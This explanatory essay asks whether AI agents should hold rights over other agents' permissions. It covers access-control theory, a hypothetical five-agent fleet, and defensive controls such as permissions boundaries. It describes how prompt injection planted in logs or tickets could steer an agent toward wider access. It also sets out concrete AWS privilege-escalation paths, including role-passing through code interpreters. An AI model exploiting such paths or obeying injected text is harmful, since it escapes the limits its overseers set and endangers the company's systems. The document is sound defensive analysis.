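# Should AI agents ever hold rights to administer the permissions of other agents?

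## What does it mean for one AI agent to administer another's permissions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. Some organisations run a number of agents as an agent fleet, whose members share systems and can hand work to one another. Each agent has permission to do some things and not others, and those permissions need to change as the work changes. Human administrators have traditionally made these changes with the help of scripts, but an agent could make them too. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, customers of that service, which grants temporary access, can already appoint an agent to approve other parties' requests.

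### Identity and permission

The standard terms of access control apply to agents much as they do to people. A principal is any identity that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program or an agent. In authentication, a principal proves who it is with a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token. Authorisation is the separate decision about what an authenticated principal may do.

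AWS's *How IAM works* explains how Amazon's cloud identity and access management system authenticates a principal and then authorizes its requests. The principal authenticates first. Each request it then makes includes its identity, the action and the resource, and the system checks these against its policies, the written rules that allow or deny actions. Requests are denied by default. An explicit "allow" in a policy overrides that default, but an explicit "deny" in any policy overrides every allow. If the company has also set a ceiling (a maximum set of permissions, fixed from outside, that no grant can exceed), the ceiling must allow the request as well. The account's root user, its original all-powerful login, is generally exempt from these rules.

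Writing a separate policy for each principal would be tedious, so administrators bundle permissions into named roles and assign principals to them. According to *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009), the permissions in a role change slowly while people come and go, so the administrator's daily work consists of adding members to roles and removing them. Roles can also contain other roles. In the paper's hospital example, anyone who becomes a Doctor automatically gets the permissions of an Intern and a Healer.

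A credential is weaker evidence of identity than it looks. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warn in *Back to the Future* that a static key or bearer token works for whoever presents it, including a thief. They want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of logging in as a user.

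A further complication is that an agent can act in two capacities. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents acting explicitly for a user from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent with no user present. When an agent acts for a user, the user's permissions must limit what it can do. AWS advises sending the user's identity along as signed data in these cases. If the agent takes over the user's role instead, it gets all of the user's permissions for the whole session, and the records no longer show whether the user or the agent acted.

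### Five agents and their permissions

Consider a software company with five agents. A planner reads support tickets and hands out work. A coder changes the code, a deployer puts finished code onto the production servers that customers use, and a billing reader answers questions about invoices. The access agent sets the permissions of the other four. On an ordinary morning the fleet might look like this:

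| Agent | Tickets | Code | Logs | Production | Invoices | Other agents' permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | read, write | – | – | – | – | – |
| Coder | – | read, write | – | – | – | – |
| Deployer | – | read | read | deploy | – | – |
| Billing reader | – | – | – | – | read | – |
| Access agent | read | – | – | – | – | change |

Most of the table covers rights to use resources, such as the coder's right to edit files. The access agent has few rights of this kind. It can read tickets, to check the reasons other agents give for their requests, but it can't open invoices. It can, however, rewrite the rows above its own. This is an administrative right, a right to change what some principal may do. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* makes the same distinction by listing Permissions management as a separate category from List, Read, Tagging and Write. It advises customers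 to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes Permissions management actions.

An access review that covers only what each agent can read or change would rank the access agent as the most harmless of the five. It would miss what Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls gatekeeping, where an agent with no direct access to sensitive data can still have the authority to approve somebody else's access to it.

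Passing on one's own authority differs from the access agent's job. Suppose the planner, which can read every ticket, gives the coder a bug to fix and the right to read that one ticket. *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* (2020) calls this user delegation, in which a principal hands over a subset of the rights it can use itself. In administrative delegation, the issuer assigns rights that it cannot use. The difference matters for safety because the planner's own permissions limit what it can give away. It cannot pass on access to invoices, for example, because it has none. The access agent's job has no such limit, so only rules set by someone else can limit its grants.

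*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules of this kind, called meta-permissions, which govern the permissions a given agent may grant to others. The paper's reason is that being good at a task does not make an agent good at judging who else should do it. The coder may write excellent code but judge poorly whether another agent should have access to the repository.

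### One request, from start to expiry

The coder has no access to the logs because the company follows the principle of least privilege, under which a principal holds only the permissions its task requires. This limits the damage when a principal makes a mistake or someone steals its credential. The principle dates from the 1970s, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) acknowledges that organisations rarely achieve it.

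Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because a user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent decides how to reach it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists among its open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. A common workaround is to keep an agent's standing permissions small and grant more for the length of a task. Microsoft recommends this for agents, with an automatic return to the baseline when the task ends, and warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

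Now a release fails, and the planner asks the coder to find out why. The coder needs to read the log store for an hour. On a service like Google Cloud's, a person on the security team has already set the terms for this temporary access in what Google calls an entitlement. It names the role (log reader), the principals that may request it (the coder, say), the longest they may hold it (one hour) and the approver (the access agent). It also requires a reason for the request.

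At ten o'clock the coder requests an hour of log access and gives the failed release as its reason. According to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, a request for immediate access expires if nobody approves or denies it within 24 hours. The access agent confirms that the ticket is open and that the planner has assigned it to the coder, then approves the request.

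The approval takes effect when the service, which is ordinary software, adds an entry that assigns the coder the log-reader role with a time condition. When the coder next tries to read a log, it authenticates as before, and an enforcement point checks the request against policy. The enforcement point is software outside the model that can refuse an action regardless of the model's reasoning. This time the policy allows the request, so the coder can read the log.

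If the coder finds the fault in ten minutes, it can hand the access back early. Otherwise the time condition fails at eleven, the service removes the role, and the coder's next attempt to read is refused. The audit log records who asked, who approved, which role the coder held and for how long. Changes take time to spread through a large cloud, so both the start and the end of the hour are approximate. The expiry ends only the coder's access to the log store. The coder still has whatever it copied during the hour because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a cached result can outlive access to its source.

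A person wrote the terms of this loan, the coder requested it, the access agent decided whether to grant it, and the service made the change. Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no principal can complete it alone.

### Prompt injection

The logs that the coder has just read contain text written by outsiders, perhaps whatever a customer typed into a form just before the error. If an attacker has typed an instruction there, the coder may follow it. In this attack, called prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Zhou and Zhang explain that this works because an agent decides what to do next from a context that mixes instructions with outside observations, whereas conventional software keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data. The attack is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect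 when the text is planted in a log, a web page or a document.

Authentication doesn't help here because the coder's identity is genuine and its credential is valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Tomašev and colleagues cite it as a reason for strict gates on high-stakes permissions.

The access agent is also exposed to attack because it bases its decisions on text. That text includes tickets and the reason on the coder's request, which the coder may have written after reading the attacker's line. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information, which can inform a decision without having the authority to grant anything, from approval, which is an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. A ticket may be good evidence that a release has failed, but a sentence in it stating that the coder now needs access to production is not an approval, however official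 it sounds. Writing this distinction into the access agent's instructions would not be enough to enforce it. Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries among the common pitfalls of agent deployments.

### Seven administrative rights

"Administering permissions" covers at least seven rights, and goes well beyond approving an hour of log access. Whether an agent should ever hold one of these rights may depend on which right it is.

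1. Recommend a change. The access agent notices that the deployer has not read a log in three months and drafts a proposal to withdraw the permission. Nothing happens until someone with the power to make the change accepts it.

2. Revoke or narrow. The billing reader starts to download invoices by the thousand, and the access agent cuts it off, or limits it to the current month. This right covers only the removal of access. Deleting a "deny" rule also removes something, but it can widen what a principal may do, so it belongs with the editing of policies.

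3. Pass on part of one's own authority. The planner lets the coder read the one ticket it is working on. Tomašev and colleagues would require each such handoff to convey a strict subset of what the giver holds, a property known as attenuation.

4. Grant from a fixed list, with expiry, under a ceiling. The hour of log access is the model case. The access agent gives out a right that it does not have, but it chooses only whether to say yes, and it cannot add to the list or extend the hour.

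5. Create identities or issue credentials. In a busy week the company wants a second coder, so the access agent registers a new principal and issues it a key. In AWS the first step is an action called CreateUser. The fleet now has a member that did not exist before, and if the key is a bearer credential, anyone who gets hold of it can act as that member.

6. Edit roles and policies freely. The access agent adds "deploy to production" to the coder role. Every principal with that role gains the permission at once, including any that join later. Assigning a principal to an existing role is a much smaller act than rewriting the role.

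7. Edit ceilings, approval rules or audit logs. The access agent raises the longest loan from an hour to a month, drops the rule that a person must approve access to production, or deletes yesterday's records. These are the controls that bound the other rights and the evidence of how anyone used them.

The order runs only roughly from less reach to more, since revoking a permission at the wrong moment can halt a release, and a new identity with no permissions can do almost nothing. Commercial systems don't divide the work this way either. AWS's label "Permissions management" covers the action that rewrites the access policy of a single storage bucket, and also most actions in AWS Organizations, the service a company uses to set permission ceilings on whole accounts. A company that wants its access agent to grant temporary access to the logs but never change a ceiling therefore has to choose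 which individual actions to allow, rather than rely on such labels.

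## How can a small right over permissions grow into full control?

On a cloud such as Amazon's, the deployer needs two rights. One lets it start a program on a new server. The other lets it attach an existing role to that program, which gives the program the permissions it needs, for example to read the product database. Neither looks like much of an administrative right, because the deployer can't edit a policy, add anyone to a role or issue a key.

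Suppose the company has three roles that a server can run with. The web role reads the product database, and the backup role reads stored files. The setup role, which an engineer created when the company opened its account, has administrator rights. If the deployer may attach any of the three, it can start a server with the setup role and choose the code that runs there. That code runs with administrator rights and can change anyone's permissions, including the deployer's.

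| | What the deployer holds on paper | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code | read | read, write |
| Logs | read | read, delete |
| Production | deploy | any change |
| Tickets | – | read, write |
| Invoices | – | read |
| Other agents' permissions | – | change |

The deployer uses rights it has to obtain rights that nobody meant it to have, which security engineers call privilege escalation. An escalation path is the combination of permissions and circumstances that makes this possible. Here the path consists of two ordinary permissions and a forgotten role.

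### Drawing the fleet as a graph

A directed graph makes such paths easier to find. Each principal and each role is a node, and there is an edge from u to v when u can come to act as v. Write P(v) for the permissions that policies give directly to v, and R(u) for the set of nodes that one can reach from u by following edges, including u itself. The real authority of u is then everything held by the nodes in R(u):

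A(u) = the union of P(v) over all v in R(u)

The deployer has an edge to each of the three server roles. One of these, the setup role, is an administrator and can issue credentials for any other principal, so it has an edge to every agent in the fleet. The deployer can therefore act as the billing reader in two steps, through the setup role, although no policy mentions the deployer and the billing reader together.

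Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a collection of deliberately vulnerable AWS environments for practice, includes a longer example. A storage bucket is open to one role, but a second role can take on that role, a third can take on the second, and an ordinary user can take on the third. The bucket's permissions show only one role with access, but all three roles and the user can get in.

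Once the graph exists, finding R(u) is easy, because a standard search visits each node and edge at most once. Drawing the edges correctly is much harder, since AWS decides each request by combining several kinds of policy, and a policy statement can cover more than its author intended. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), which announces a commercial tool for drawing these graphs, gives the example of a role that trusts a whole account. This can let every principal in the account take on the role, including principals created after the policy. A company that registers a second coder in that account may give that coder an edge to the role without making any decision about the role.

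SpecterOps also lists permissions that amount to administrator access, including attaching a policy, creating an access key for another user and editing one's own policy. The access agent may need some of these for its work. If it can create keys for any principal, it can act as any of them and so controls the whole account.

However, the graph is only a snapshot, and each change the access agent makes can add or remove edges. Even if the deployer has no path to an administrator now, a few harmless-looking grants might create one within hours. To rule this out, a company has to consider every graph the fleet could create, as well as the current one.

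### The safety question

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject (anything that can act) and a column for each object (anything one can have rights to, including the subjects). Each cell contains the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. The table of the five agents and their permissions is roughly such a matrix.

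A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command first checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a list of operations drawn from six basic ones: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object, and destroy an object. In one of the paper's examples, a command lets the owner of a file allow a friend to read it. The command checks that "own" is in the owner's cell for that file and then enters "read" into the friend's cell for the same file.

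A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it before. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a given right. Leaking isn't bad in itself, since all sharing is leaking in this sense. The question becomes useful when we choose a particular right and exclude the people we trust to grant it. A more specific version is whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right over a given object. For the software company, it might be whether the coder can ever obtain the right to deploy to production, if the security team makes no mistakes and every agent does whatever the rules permit.

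This question suits AI agents because their behaviour is hard to predict. The analysis makes no assumptions about what a subject wants or the order of events. It covers everything the subject could do, so it already includes an agent taken over by a prompt injection.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They did this by showing how to build a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a long tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules specifies, for each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right. A classic result is that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final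 state.

The access matrix imitates the machine as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. If the third cell holds the symbol X, the third subject has the right "X" over itself.
3. The machine's state becomes another such right. Only the subject under the head has it, so this one entry records both the state and the position of the head.
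4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol and enters the new state in the neighbouring subject.
5. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject to serve as the next cell.

At most one command can apply at each point, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

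Writing a separate checker for each system fails too. Harrison and colleagues built a single fixed set of commands that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, and no algorithm can sort the safe starting matrices for those commands from the unsafe ones. Forbidding the removal of rights doesn't help either. According to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the question stays undecidable in the monotonic case, in which nothing is ever deleted or destroyed.

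### Systems that can be checked

Harrison and colleagues also showed that the safety question is easier for systems with simpler rules. If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can always answer it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in part of the original treatment of this case and supplied a corrected proof. The restriction is too tight for most real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, as does registering a new agent and giving it a permission.

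Another option is to forbid creating subjects and objects. The matrix can then take only finitely many forms, so a computer could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that a well-chosen set of rules can make the question easy even with no limit on creation. They warned that the basic operations of a protection system can look simple and still interact in very complex ways. Their approach, which became known as the take-grant model, represents the system as a graph whose edges carry rights. It allows four kinds of change. A subject with the "take" right over a node can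 copy any right the node has. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights.

These rules have a surprising consequence. Suppose the planner can take rights from the coder. One would expect rights to flow only from the coder to the planner, but the two can reverse the flow if they cooperate:

1. The coder creates a new node, call it a box, and gives itself the take and grant rights over it.
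2. The planner takes the coder's grant right over the box.
3. The planner uses this to put its own right to read tickets into the box.
4. The coder takes the right to read tickets out of the box.

Every step follows the rules, yet the coder ends up with a right it could not have obtained directly. Among nodes that can all act, the direction of a take or grant edge therefore doesn't matter. Rights can spread along any chain of such edges, so answering the safety question only requires checking whether two nodes are connected. A computer can do this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Passive nodes such as files complicate the test, but it still runs in linear time.

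The take-grant model trades flexibility for this speed. Its rules can't express a condition such as "only if the coder is not also a deployer", and companies want many such conditions. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* nonetheless concludes that, with suitable extensions, the model can be used to find security flaws in existing systems.

### Administrators and roles

Most companies manage permissions through roles, and researchers have also studied the safety question for roles. In administrative role-based access control, rules determine which administrators may put whom into which roles. For example, a rule might let a member of the security team make any employee who is not an auditor a deployer. Other rules determine who can remove people from roles and which roles nobody may hold at the same time.

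*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, illustrates this with a bank. Alice decides who is an employee, Adam appoints and removes loan officers, and Andy appoints and removes cashiers. Nobody can be both a loan officer and a cashier. Bob is a loan officer. If Alice and Adam initiate no changes, he can't become a cashier, because he would first have to stop being a loan officer, and only Adam can remove him from that role. The bank can use this analysis to see whom it is relying on.

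How hard it is to determine, in general, whether a given user can ever get into a given role depends heavily on the kinds of rule in use. Jha and colleagues worked out the main cases. In the table, NP-complete means that a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

| Conditions for assigning a role | Removal from roles | Mutually exclusive roles | Difficulty |
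|---|---|---|---|
| Required and forbidden roles | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Required and forbidden roles | yes | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Required roles only | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Required and forbidden roles | no | yes or no | NP-complete |
| Required roles only | no | yes | NP-complete |
| Required roles only | yes | no | linear time |
| None | yes | yes | at most quadratic time |

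Checking whether a user can reach a target role is easy when the rules only require the user to have certain other roles first, because gaining a role never blocks another. A computer can keep adding every role the rules allow until none are left to add, then check whether the user has reached the target. This method fails when there are forbidden roles or exclusions, because gaining one role can then block another. If the rules also allow removal, a user may have to gain and lose the same roles many times, and the shortest route to the target can be exponentially long.

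*Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* likewise finds the general problem PSPACE-complete, and adds that one administrator's changes can interact with another's in ways neither intended. Reviewers can't expect to find these interactions by inspecting the rules one at a time.

These are worst cases, and Jha and colleagues also tested two existing software tools on particular cases. On a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory, both tools solved the bank example in about a tenth of a second or less. Neither could solve a randomly generated system with 100 roles and 250 rules until a preliminary step discarded the rules that could not affect the answer. That left 20 rules, and each tool then finished within a second. But a smaller system of 25 roles and 79 rules, 57 of them relevant, took one tool 73 seconds, and the other ran out of memory. The number of relevant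 rules mattered more than the size of the organisation. This is encouraging for a fleet of five agents, and perhaps for much larger ones, though seven test systems is a small sample.

The analysis assumes that only trusted people can change which permissions belong to a role, and that nobody can gain an administrative role under the rules being studied. These assumptions fit an access agent that assigns agents to fixed roles, but not one that changes the roles' permissions.

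### What the theorem means for delegation

If the undecidability result ruled out letting agents administer permissions, it would rule out human administrators too, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what the subjects are. Harrison and colleagues didn't treat it as a reason to stop delegating such rights. They compared it to a result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people routinely design languages and prove that their grammars are unambiguous.

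Li and Tripunitara addressed a similar misreading in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (2005). Other researchers had claimed that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, the common arrangement in which owners decide who may use their files. Li and Tripunitara gave an algorithm that decides safety for a well-known scheme of this type, due to Graham and Denning, in time cubic in the size of the input. Subjects in that scheme can create objects without limit and pass on rights, so neither ability alone makes safety undecidable. Safety is undecidable in the 1976 model because its commands can combine creation with arbitrary checks and several changes at once.

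The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict the kinds of grant that are possible, though it applies differently to different administrative rights. If an access agent may edit roles and policies freely, safety is quite easy to decide, because the agent can give any right to anyone at any time. Every right can leak, which is a reason to object to free editing even without the theorem.

An access agent is much easier to check if it can only grant temporary access from a fixed list. Say the list has ten items and the fleet has four other agents. There are 2^40, or about a trillion, combinations of who holds what. But if each item only adds permissions, and none of them lets an agent create principals or edit policies, the company can cover every combination with a single graph in which all four agents hold all ten items at once. If no agent can reach an administrator in that graph, no sequence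 of grants from the list can get it there, whatever the access agent decides and whoever deceives it. The test may report a path that needs two items no agent would ever hold together, and the company would then have to investigate or shorten the list. The test also assumes that people don't change the roles in the meantime.

Li and Tripunitara also point out that a trusted subject can serve as an intermediary for someone else's escalation. Harrison and colleagues had suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis because they would not leak anything. If a company deletes its trusted access agent this way, the analysis will miss every path that runs through that agent. The company should instead leave the agent in the graph and exclude only the changes that the agent would start by itself.

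All of this assumes that the company knows which edges exist. The rules are given in the mathematical models, but people have to discover them in a commercial cloud with hundreds of services.

### Escalation paths in AWS

Researchers have been cataloguing escalation paths in AWS since at least 2018, when Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs described 21. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue, divided into five families, that contained 65 paths in December 2025. Each entry describes how a principal with certain permissions can, under certain circumstances, gain another principal's permissions or add to its own.

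- In self-escalation, a principal changes its own permissions, for instance by writing a new version of a policy that applies to it.
- In principal access, it gets hold of another principal directly, for instance by creating an access key for another user.
- In new role-passing, it starts something that runs code, attaches a more powerful role to it and acts through the code. The deployer's path belongs here.
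- In existing role-passing, it changes the code of something that is already running with a more powerful role.
- In credential access, it reads a place where someone may have left credentials, such as the settings of a program. Datadog had not yet listed any paths of this type in December 2025, because it was unsure whether they belonged.

A careful reviewer would notice the rights in the first two families, because they are plainly administrative. Role-passing is harder to spot because it comes from a sensible design. A program in the cloud needs its own identity, and storing a permanent key in it would be risky. AWS therefore lets customers attach a role to a server and gives the code running there temporary credentials for that role. As a result, anyone who chooses the code can decide how the role is used.

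AWS treats the right to attach a role as a separate permission, called PassRole, which can be limited to particular roles. Without this separation, anyone able to start a server could give it any role that the server was able to use. A principal can escalate if it has permission to start a server and its PassRole permission covers a role more powerful than itself. That role must also trust the server service and be set up for attachment to a server. To gain full control in one step, the principal needs a role with administrator rights. If the software company deletes its setup role, the deployer keeps both permissions but can no longer use them to gain administrator rights.

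The same pattern recurs wherever AWS runs code for a customer. Datadog found it in services for servers, short functions, data processing and AI, among others. A new service that runs code under a role is likely to bring a new variant. Some variants go undocumented because they are so similar to known ones. For example, people already knew that a user could pass a role to AWS's service for building infrastructure from templates, but nobody had documented the equivalent path through its feature for building from one template in many places.

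Existing role-passing doesn't require the permission to attach a role, since someone else has already attached it. Suppose the coder may replace the code of any of the company's cloud functions, small programs that run when something triggers them. Datadog lists four things that determine what the coder gains. If there are no functions, the coder gains nothing. If the functions have no roles, the coder can change their code but gains no permissions. If none of the roles is an administrator, the coder may gain some permissions but not full control, at least not directly. If nothing triggers the function, the new code never runs.

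That last condition is important in a fleet because another agent may be able to fulfil it. If the planner can trigger functions but not change them, and the coder can change them but not trigger them, neither agent has the complete path, but an attacker who influences both does. Reviewing agents one by one can miss a path that two of them complete together, so the graph of a fleet should include what agents can reach jointly.

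### Role-passing through an agent service

Amazon's service for running AI agents, Bedrock AgentCore, has also created ways to gain further permissions. Its code interpreter tool gives an agent an isolated environment for running code it has written. Customers can create custom interpreters and attach a role to them so that the code can, for example, read a storage bucket.

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, written after the service's preview release in July 2025, shows that any principal with permission to invoke the interpreter, not just an agent, can send it code directly, and that the code runs with the interpreter's role. In the graph, the right to invoke such an interpreter is an edge to its role, although it sounds like a right to use a tool. The interpreter's more restricted "sandbox" mode blocked many requests to other AWS services but still allowed some operations on stored files.

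When Sonrai examined the service, it lacked two common safeguards. Customers could not attach a policy to the interpreter specifying who may use it, and AWS did not log invocations unless the customer turned on, and paid for, an additional type of logging. Sonrai's remedy was an organisation-wide rule that denies access to everyone except the intended agent. Sonrai called this cumbersome because the developer who creates an interpreter usually can't set such a rule.

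A principal can also create a new interpreter and attach a powerful role to it, if the principal has permission to do both and the role trusts the service. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a detection rule for security teams, raises an alert when anyone creates an interpreter, an agent runtime or a browser tool with a role attached. Ordinary setup begins the same way as an attack, so it triggers the alert too.

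The largest set of edges came from a starter toolkit that creates an agent along with a role for it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that this role applied to every AgentCore resource in the account. An agent set up this way could invoke every other agent and every code interpreter, including interpreters whose roles had far more access than its own. Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS responded that nobody should use these roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation that they are meant for development and testing.

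Being able to invoke an agent gives less control than being able to act as it, because the invoked agent can refuse a request. How often it would refuse a malicious request is uncertain, so a cautious analyst would still include the link in the graph. In an account with these default roles, the planner could contact the access agent directly, so an attacker who took over the planner through a malicious ticket would be one step from the agent that sets everyone's permissions.

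### How complete is the map?

The catalogue continues to grow, partly with the help of AI. Seth Art, the Datadog researcher who wrote it, described his method at a conference in June 2026. Art's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026) says that language models suggest new attacks quickly but also invent ones that don't work. He therefore runs each attack a model proposes through an automated test with a fixed outcome and publishes only those that succeed. Art reports finding "over a dozen" new paths this way. Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), a third-party summary of the talk, gives the number as 17. Art's *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (2026), from the same month, points to several more paths within AgentCore that Sergio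 Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust had demonstrated.

The December figure of 65 is therefore probably too low now. Datadog's practice collection had more than 100 environments in May 2026, but this isn't an updated count of paths, because the collection also includes multi-step chains and misconfigurations that involve no escalation between principals.

Software that scans an account for escalation paths still misses many of them. The open-source tools that Datadog evaluated all missed the same 27 of the 65 paths (42%) in the December catalogue. A company could run all of these tools, fix everything they report and still have a path open. In 2021, Art tested four tools against an earlier collection of 31 paths, and each found between 14 and 22.

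haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) breaks its results down by tool, which Datadog's announcement didn't do, but it covers a different set of paths. Its author wrote one of the five tools, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the 57 paths from that tool's catalogue. He discloses this and gives separate results for the other 32 paths, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Tool | All 57 paths | The 32 independent paths |
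|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 (93%) | 28 (88%) |
| Prowler | 37 (65%) | 31 (97%) |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 (35%) | 20 (63%) |
| PMapper | 19 (33%) | 14 (44%) |
| CloudFox | 4 (7%) | 1 (3%) |

Prowler missed only one of the independent paths, a chain in which a principal takes on three roles in succession. The checks behind its score identify dangerous policies but don't show which principals can reach which others. PMapper, which draws a graph, found the chain, though its last release was in January 2022. Prowler now also offers graph analysis, described in its *Attack Paths*, for risks that individual checks can't detect.

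Scanners also raise false alarms. The permission to replace a function's code is harmless in an account without functions, but a tool that looks only at permissions will still report it. After the 2021 tests, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* concluded that no tool could identify every known path while also removing every false positive. Tools handle this trade-off differently. Cloud-audit reports the permission to add a policy to a role only if the principal can also take on that role, whereas Prowler reports it either way.

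A catalogue of paths shows what is possible, but it gives little information about how often companies leave a given path open or how often attackers use it. The scanner comparison does not weight the paths by how often they appear in real incidents, because such data was hard to find. According to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker on November 28, 2025 who started with credentials left in a public storage bucket. The attacker inserted code into a cloud function, which is existing role-passing, and had full administrative access within eight minutes, much too fast for a weekly review of permissions to prevent. The intrusion involved 19 principals, and Sysdig saw strong signs that the attacker was using a language model to explore the account and write code.

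Because the map is incomplete, removing what many paths have in common is safer than closing them one at a time. Every variant of new role-passing requires a powerful role that the principal is allowed to attach. If the software company limits the deployer to attaching the web role, the deployer can no longer pass the setup role to a server, a function, a code interpreter or any service Amazon releases later. This change also covers paths that no scanner detects. It wouldn't stop the coder from altering a function that already runs as an administrator. To prevent that, the company would have to remove the function's administrator role.

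## Can an administrator be limited in what it may grant?

Cloud providers offer several ways to limit what an administrator can grant. On AWS the main one is the permissions boundary, which limits the permissions a user or role can get from its own policies. A boundary looks like any other policy but grants nothing. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers. An administrator attaches an ordinary policy that would otherwise let her create users. Shirley still can't do anything, because her boundary doesn't include creating users and no policy grants her the storage, monitoring or servers that it does include.

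An action has to appear in both places, so the effective permissions are an intersection. Many companies also set limits on whole accounts, which adds another term:

E = (G ∩ B ∩ O) \ D

Here G is what the principal's own policies grant, B is what its boundary allows, O is what the organisation allows in that account, and D is what any applicable policy explicitly denies. Leaving an action out of B usually blocks it, but only an explicit denial always does.

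The organisation-wide limits are called service control policies. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they apply to every user and role in the organisation's member accounts, and to each account's root user, which permissions boundaries don't restrict. Even a local administrator with every permission AWS offers can't exceed them. But they have no effect in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation, or on the special roles that AWS services use to work with each other. A company that put its access agent in the management account would therefore lose this protection. Anyone with enough permissions in that account can also switch off service control policies, which detaches all of them at once, and switching them back on doesn't reattach them.

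AWS recommends a permissions boundary for every agent's role. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists omitting one as a common mistake, because an agent that can create or modify policies could then escalate its own privileges.

### An agent in Zhang's place

In AWS's main example, María administers a company's account and wants Zhang to create users for her. The new users must not manage other users or their permissions, open the storage bucket that holds the logs, access one particular server, or remove their own boundaries. Suppose the access agent takes over Zhang's job and has to register a second coder. María, a human, writes three policies.

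| Policy | How María uses it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| New-user ceiling | Boundary for every new user | Allows storage, servers, monitoring, a database service and control of one's own password and keys; denies the logs bucket and the one server |
| Agent's ceiling | Boundary for the access agent | Allows a list of user-management actions, under conditions, and monitoring |
| Agent's permissions | Ordinary policy for the access agent | Allows all user and permission management, some monitoring and listing the contents of one bucket |

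The agent's ordinary policy is surprisingly broad, since it covers every action in AWS's identity system. The agent's ceiling cuts this down, and three conditions in it hold the arrangement together:

- The agent can create a user only if the same request attaches the new-user ceiling. It can add policies only to users who have that ceiling.
- It can't edit or delete either ceiling, or switch to a different version of one.
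- It can't remove the boundary from any user, including itself.

Without the condition on creation, the agent could create a user with no ceiling and give that user administrator rights. Without the other two conditions, the agent could attach the required ceiling and then widen or remove it.

In AWS's example, Zhang forgets to include the boundary when he tries to create a user called Nikhil, and AWS rejects the request. The request succeeds once he adds the boundary. The same check would stop an access agent from creating a user without the boundary, even if the agent forgot its instructions or followed an attacker's, because AWS makes the check outside the model. Zhang also attaches a policy that gives Nikhil full power to manage users. AWS accepts this, but Nikhil still can't create a user or edit his own policies, because his boundary doesn't include those actions.

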